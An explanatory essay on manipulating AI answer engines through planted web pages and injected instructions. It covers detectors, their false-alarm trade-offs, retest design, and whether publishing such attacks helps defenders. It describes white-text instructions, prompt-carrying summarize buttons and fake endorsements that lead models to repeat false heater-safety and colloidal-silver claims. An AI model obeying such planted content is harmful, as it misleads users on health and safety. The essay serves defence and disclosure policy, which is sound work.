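A careful maker of a safe heater would publish cut-out times, quote the laboratory that measured them and put the results in a table. The makers of the Norvik 40 did the same with invented figures. Readers want statistics, quotations and clear structure from a good source, so a defence that penalizes these features also penalizes good sources.

GEO-Flag shows how easily a detector can pick up the wrong feature. Chu and colleagues collected 3,200 pages on health, finance, technology and travel, of which 2,000 had gone through one of eight kinds of optimization. The other 1,200 had no GEO. People had written some of these before October 2022, an AI had only polished others, and an AI had written the rest from a summary. Most existing detectors relied on signs of AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, scored well overall, but among pages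 without GEO, its false alarm rate differed by 77 percentage points between those that began as AI writing and those that began as human writing.

Their own detector learns from pairs of pages. If $z$ is the detector's score, $x_o$ the original page, $x_g$ its optimized version and $x_p$ a version that an AI has only polished, the training penalizes

$$\max\big(0,\;m-z(x_g)+z(x_o)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big|z(x_p)-z(x_o)\big|$$

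The first term pushes the score up by at least a margin $m$ when someone optimizes the page. The second keeps the score steady when an AI only corrects the prose. Accuracy rose from 84% to 93%, and the gap in false alarms shrank from 26 to 11 percentage points.

The published scores imply that the detector still wrongly flagged 14 of 120 honest AI-written pages (12%), but only 2 of 240 honest pages that began as human writing. In a further test it flagged only 3 of 281 honest pages, but all of those dated from before October 2022, when far fewer pages were AI-written.

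Most detectors have a threshold that decides how much suspicion is enough. The two filters described earlier show what happens when a company moves it:

| Detector and threshold | What it judges | Manipulated texts caught | Honest texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GEO Guard, strict | Passages | 65% | 2.6% (1.5% if honestly optimized) |
| C-GEO Guard, looser | Passages | 90% | 10.7% (9.0% if honestly optimized) |
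| SCI-Defense, strict | Product listings and web passages | 90% and 96% | 1.2% |
| SCI-Defense, looser | Product listings and web passages | 96% and 98% | 2.5% |

SCI-Defense's error rate of 1.2% is the smallest of these, but it still amounts to about 69 honest texts in 576 ranked lists, so as many as one list in eight contained an honest item that the system demoted. When manipulation is rare, most of the pages a detector demotes can be honest. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 retrieved pages are manipulated. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest would flag 9 manipulated pages and about 12 honest ones.

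The same problem affects estimates of how common GEO is. Chu and colleagues ran their detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 898 of them (8.9%). The share was 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% for those last modified in 2026. If a quarter of all the pages were honest but AI-written, a 12% error rate on those pages would account for about 300 of the flags, and a growing share of AI-written pages could explain part of the rise. Chu and colleagues present the figures as estimates and recommend the detector for transparency and risk analysis, not for automatic blocking.

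The studies disagree on whether a defence should block optimized pages whose facts are correct. *Counter-GEO-Bench* uses these pages as controls and counts blocking them as an error, while Li and colleagues' test counts keeping them out of the answer as a success. A company has to settle this before it picks a defence. If the aim is to stop people from reading false claims, the *Counter-GEO-Bench* view fits better, because good formatting on an accurate page doesn't harm readers.

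### The retest

A software retest covers the original input, variants of it and ordinary use. An answer engine needs the same three checks, but each must be run many times.

The tester starts with the original questions and the original page. If the forum has deleted the post, asking the live engine again proves little, because the engine may have nothing to retrieve. The tester should put the saved copy into a test account's search results and measure acceptance, then check separately whether the live search still returns the post.

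The tester should then try variants that make the same false claim in another format, on another domain, with and without supporting pages, and in the words of a different writer or model. C-GEO Guard did worse against independently written instructions, which is a good reason to have someone other than the defence's designer write the variants. The tester should also revise the variants that fail, as a GEO firm would.

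The last group is honest pages, which should include the hard cases: optimized but accurate comparisons, AI-written pages with correct facts, and reviews of little-known brands. The sample has to be fairly large. With 3 false alarms in 281 pages, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0.4% to 3.1%, and a rate at the upper end would be a serious problem for a large shopping site.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine's company has added a filter. The model now repeats the Norvik 40 claim from the original post in 1 of 50 runs, down from 46. With reworded versions of the post, it still repeats the claim in 29 of 50. Its use of honest heater comparisons has also fallen, from 45 of 50 runs to 30. The filter apparently responds to the wording of one post and to heater comparisons in general. Reporting only the first result would make the repair look successful.

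A passed test also goes out of date, because the model, the search provider and the index can all change. A defence that depends on a language model can drift too. Yu and colleagues scored 180 texts five times, with differently worded instructions in some rounds, and the decision whether to flag a text stayed the same for only 72% of them. They advise rechecking the thresholds whenever the judging model changes. Software companies handle this with regression tests, a stored set of old cases that runs automatically on every new version. An answer engine's company can do the same with saved planted and honest pages, and also run the set on a schedule to catch unannounced changes in the index.

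Outsiders have a harder time repeating a test. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without express permission, including queries that check rankings. Montti (2026), in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, argues that Google may also be feeding misleading results to automated tools to deter AI scraping. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, Google has said only that it is taking measures against abusive behavior, and has not confirmed that rank trackers are the target. If Montti is right, a script that checks Google every night for the silver claim could stop finding it while patients still see it. The dietitian would do better to ask the questions by hand from an ordinary account, though that limits the number of runs.

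## Whether finding and publishing attacks helps defenders

Testing an answer engine takes time and money, and people who sell colloidal silver can also read the published results. In the June 2026 CloudTweaks interview, Lasso's Eliya Saban defended both testing and publishing. "You cannot build meaningful defenses against an attack surface you have not mapped," Saban said, adding that vulnerability disclosure, penetration testing and red teaming all rest on that premise. Asked whether Lasso had handed out a playbook, Saban replied that adversaries do not wait for academic papers. GEO closely resembles what developers already do to help retrieval systems find documents, so a motivated seller who understands such systems would work it out anyway.

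The argument for finding and publishing attacks combines three claims: defenders need to know which attacks are possible, testing reveals them, and publishing the results helps defenders more than attackers. A company could accept the first two and still keep its findings private, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Defences that need no list of attacks

Many software protections work even when nobody knows where the bugs are. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over the code that draws the page needs another bug to get out. Mozilla also uses Rust, a programming language that rules out some very common kinds of bug. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends putting a restrictive layer around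 hard-to-patch systems and giving each component of an interconnected system only the access it needs.

The designers of these protections needed to understand the type of attack they were defending against, but not every instance of it. To build a browser sandbox, they had to know that attackers take over browsers, but not every way they do it. Similarly, a parameterized query stops malicious inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

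Answer engines have two close equivalents. A developer can train the model, or design the system around it, to take instructions only from the user and the company and to treat text from web pages as data. A developer can also limit what an answer can trigger. For example, an assistant that has read an outside page might have to ask the user before it saves a memory, sends an email or places an order.

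Separating instructions from data and limiting what the model can do both help against injected instructions. If the model reliably keeps instructions and data apart, white text telling it to recommend the Norvik 40 fails however the attacker words it. If that separation fails, the limits contain the damage. The limits also help against attacks that the separation misses. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put their instruction where the user's own words would go, so the model has no reason to treat it as data, but a confirmation step before saving a memory would still reveal it to the user.

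Neither does much about the heater comparison on the forum, which contains no instruction. Limits on actions would stop the assistant from ordering the heater itself, but they wouldn't stop a parent who has read the answer from ordering it.

One protection of this general kind does work against false claims. The company could restrict answers about nursery equipment or medical treatment to sources that strangers cannot write to, such as testing laboratories, regulators and hospitals. That would block both the silver page and the forum post without any knowledge of GEO techniques. However, the engine would also ignore the honest hobbyist who tests heaters at home, and it would find nothing on most minor brands. "No independent test found" is arguably the right answer for a nursery heater, but the same rule would make the engine nearly useless for restaurants.

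To write such a rule, the company has to know which sites strangers can write to and which subjects are dangerous. Saban is right that a defence needs this map of entry points, but the map isn't a list of working attacks, and a company can draw much of it without planting any pages. It does need to plant pages to find out whether its protections work. For example, researchers' tests on GEO pages showed that general safety filters were not a reasonable defence.

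### Whether weaknesses run out

Finding weaknesses helps defenders most if each one they find and fix leaves fewer for attackers. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that this happens in software. If it did, people should find fewer new bugs in a given version of a program each year. Rescorla checked four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, against a public database and found no reliable downward trend. When 1,391 bugs were grouped by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even the most favorable reading of the data implied that half of the bugs would remain unfound after about two and a half years.

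Rescorla then asked when reporting a bug to its vendor, who publishes it together with a fix, does less harm than silence. On the simplest assumptions, reporting wins only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub})>C_{pub}$$

where $p_r$ is the chance that a malicious person would find the same bug independently, $C_{priv}$ is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and $C_{pub}$ is the damage they do after publication, while users are slow to install the fix. If the secret phase does a fifth as much damage as the public one, $p_r$ has to exceed 83%. When bugs are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, $p_r$ is tiny and publication mostly informs attackers.

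In reply, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used Microsoft's patch announcements to show, roughly, that different people often find the same bug within a fairly short time. A second reply, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), built a cleaner record for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, by tracing 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each one. Reports of bugs that were already there at the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and by a statistical model's estimate, people had found about two thirds of these bugs by the end. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so waning interest may explain part of the fall. But *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security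 Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, added Firefox, and found that both had grown more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code.

AI has reopened the question of whether bugs run out by making them much easier to find. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that earlier scrutiny had missed. After fixing 271 vulnerabilities that the same model had found in Firefox, Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, proposed on daniel.haxx.se (2026) to test whether old bugs are running out by checking whether newly reported ones are getting younger. At the end of April, the average age of curl's vulnerabilities had not begun to fall. Schneier on Security (2026) predicted in September that the number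 of finds would keep rising for a while and then drop as the AI systems ran out of bugs to find. Old bugs in a fixed body of code probably run out, but only slowly and under sustained effort.

The web is not a fixed body of code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models software that keeps changing:

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=\eta-d-\chi$$

Here $U$ is the number of undiscovered weaknesses, $\eta$ is the rate at which new ones appear, $d$ is the rate at which people discover them, and $\chi$ is the rate at which they disappear without being found, for instance when a developer retires old code. In the model, the discovery rate is proportional to $U$, so $d=\lambda U$. If $\eta$ and $\lambda$ stay constant and $\chi$ is zero, $U$ settles at $\eta/\lambda$ and never reaches zero.

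Suppose that new products, supplements and rumours add 1,000 subjects a month on which one planted page would change an answer engine's answer. Suppose also that testers find 5% of the remaining subjects each month and, generously, that somebody repairs every one they find. With these invented numbers, the total settles at 20,000, where monthly repairs equal monthly additions. Doubling the testing lowers the total to 10,000, but the engine's company would have to keep paying for the extra testing indefinitely to hold it there.

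Attackers can also create new subjects deliberately. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) presents a software equivalent, a program that writes a new module with five new vulnerabilities every time it runs. This is weak evidence about ordinary software, because programmers don't usually add bugs on purpose. On the web, however, people routinely create new subjects on purpose, since anyone who invents a product also invents a subject that no honest page covers. Most such subjects are harmless because nobody asks about them. Most bugs are harmless too, and *Vulnerability Abundance* cites estimates that fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

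Real progress has to come through $\chi$, from changes that protect many subjects at once without a test of each. For example, a model could check whether agreeing pages are independent, or a consumer magazine could start reviewing minor heater brands. Testing helps here indirectly, by showing what kind of evidence fools a model. A model that is fooled by fake agreement between sources, for instance, can be misled about heaters, silver and products that don't exist yet. Rescorla made the same distinction for software, limiting the argument to new instances of known kinds of bug and allowing that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. By that standard, another demonstration that an engine will recommend a fake brand adds very little.

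Finding a weakness also doesn't repair it. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that the bottleneck in software has moved from finding bugs to fixing them. According to a Verizon report Sistany cites, in 2025 organizations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of actively exploited ones, down from 38% the year before. Sistany warns that a company's own list of confirmed, unfixed bugs is worth more to an attacker than its source code. A log of the questions on which planted pages work is also a list of unfixed weaknesses, and the company behind an answer engine has no patch for them. It should guard that log at least as carefully as its security bugs.

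### What publication gives each side

The closest study of the publishing question came out of a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics responded with the standard arguments for publishing software bugs, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy never works for long. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

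Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that the arguments for publishing attacks hold for software because a patch is usually quick to write, removes the bug completely and spreads easily. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and used it on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of open research, which they expected to be large.

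GEO manipulation, like voice cloning, is hard to defend against because it exploits a useful habit, in this case an answer engine's reliance on detailed, well-sourced prose. But a few companies run the main engines, so a better-trained model protects all of its users at once, whereas defending against cloned voices would require millions of people to change how they answer the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe count such centralized fixes as a reason to publish.

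Publication also does less harm when attackers already know the method, as they largely do here. GEO firms sell the service, and the national radio program Marketplace covered it in October 2026. Its story, *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real ones. But Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The people who gain most are those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. A small silver seller who has never hired a GEO firm would learn more from Lasso's work than such a firm, which would learn little.

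The companies behind the main engines are also well able to discover the problem themselves, but publication can put more pressure on them to fix it than a private report. Ozment cites work by Arora and colleagues showing that software vendors patched faster, and were more likely to patch at all, when researchers published immediately, though attacks also increased. That pressure probably matters more for GEO manipulation, because many companies exclude false answers from their reward programs. Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers three months after the hot-dog article, but there is no evidence that the article caused the change.

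Saban also publishes to warn the public, but acknowledges that the evidence that warnings work is mixed. A review of 60 studies of overreliance on AI found no complete remedy. People sometimes made worse decisions when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation, and showing them an accuracy score could raise their trust even when the score was low. Saban argues that concrete demonstrations work better than abstract warnings. This is plausible, but Saban cites no study for it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a general warning can also make people distrust true information.

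A warning helps most when it tells readers what to do. Parents choosing a heater can act on advice to look for a test by a named laboratory before trusting a safety claim about a minor brand, but not on a general warning that AI answers can be manipulated. Telling celiac patients that silver is not a treatment is also useful. Advice to check the sources would have failed in the Lasso runs where the model repeated the silver claim without citing the site.

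### What to publish and what to withhold

Rescorla's inequality gives different results for publishing a method and publishing a working attack. The chance that attackers will think of fake endorsements on their own, $p_r$, is close to 1, so publishing the method adds little damage. Another seller is far less likely to hit on the same question, forum thread and wording, so publishing those mostly creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

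Rescorla also cites research by Browne and colleagues finding that attacks on a bug stay relatively rare while only a description is public and increase sharply once someone releases a tool. A set of web pages that already manipulates an engine's answers is equivalent to such a tool.

| Possible release | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general method | Little, since firms already sell it | Engine companies and the public learn what to look for | Publish |
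| Retrieval and acceptance rates for each model | Some help in choosing a target | Pressure on weak engines and a baseline for retests | Publish |
| The exact questions and threads where a planted page works | A list of targets | Useful mainly to the engine and the site | Send to those companies |
| Finished pages and the code that writes them | A working kit | Other researchers can repeat the test | Supply on request |
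| A detector's examples and thresholds | Something to practice against | Outsiders can look for its errors | Share with vetted testers |

The last row is based on Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write and detect fake news. When the team used the detector to screen Grover's articles, those that passed were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detection system freely available. But if a detector is secret, nobody outside the company can find out whether it demotes honest sellers.

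The case for withholding finished pages is weaker than it was, since a language model can write such pages from a short description. SafeSearch generated its bad pages that way. The model can't immediately tell which drafts will succeed, but a GEO firm can easily find out by trial and error. Withholding the successful pages therefore mainly stops people who would copy a page but wouldn't run the trials. Other researchers need only send an email to get the pages, as long as someone answers the requests.
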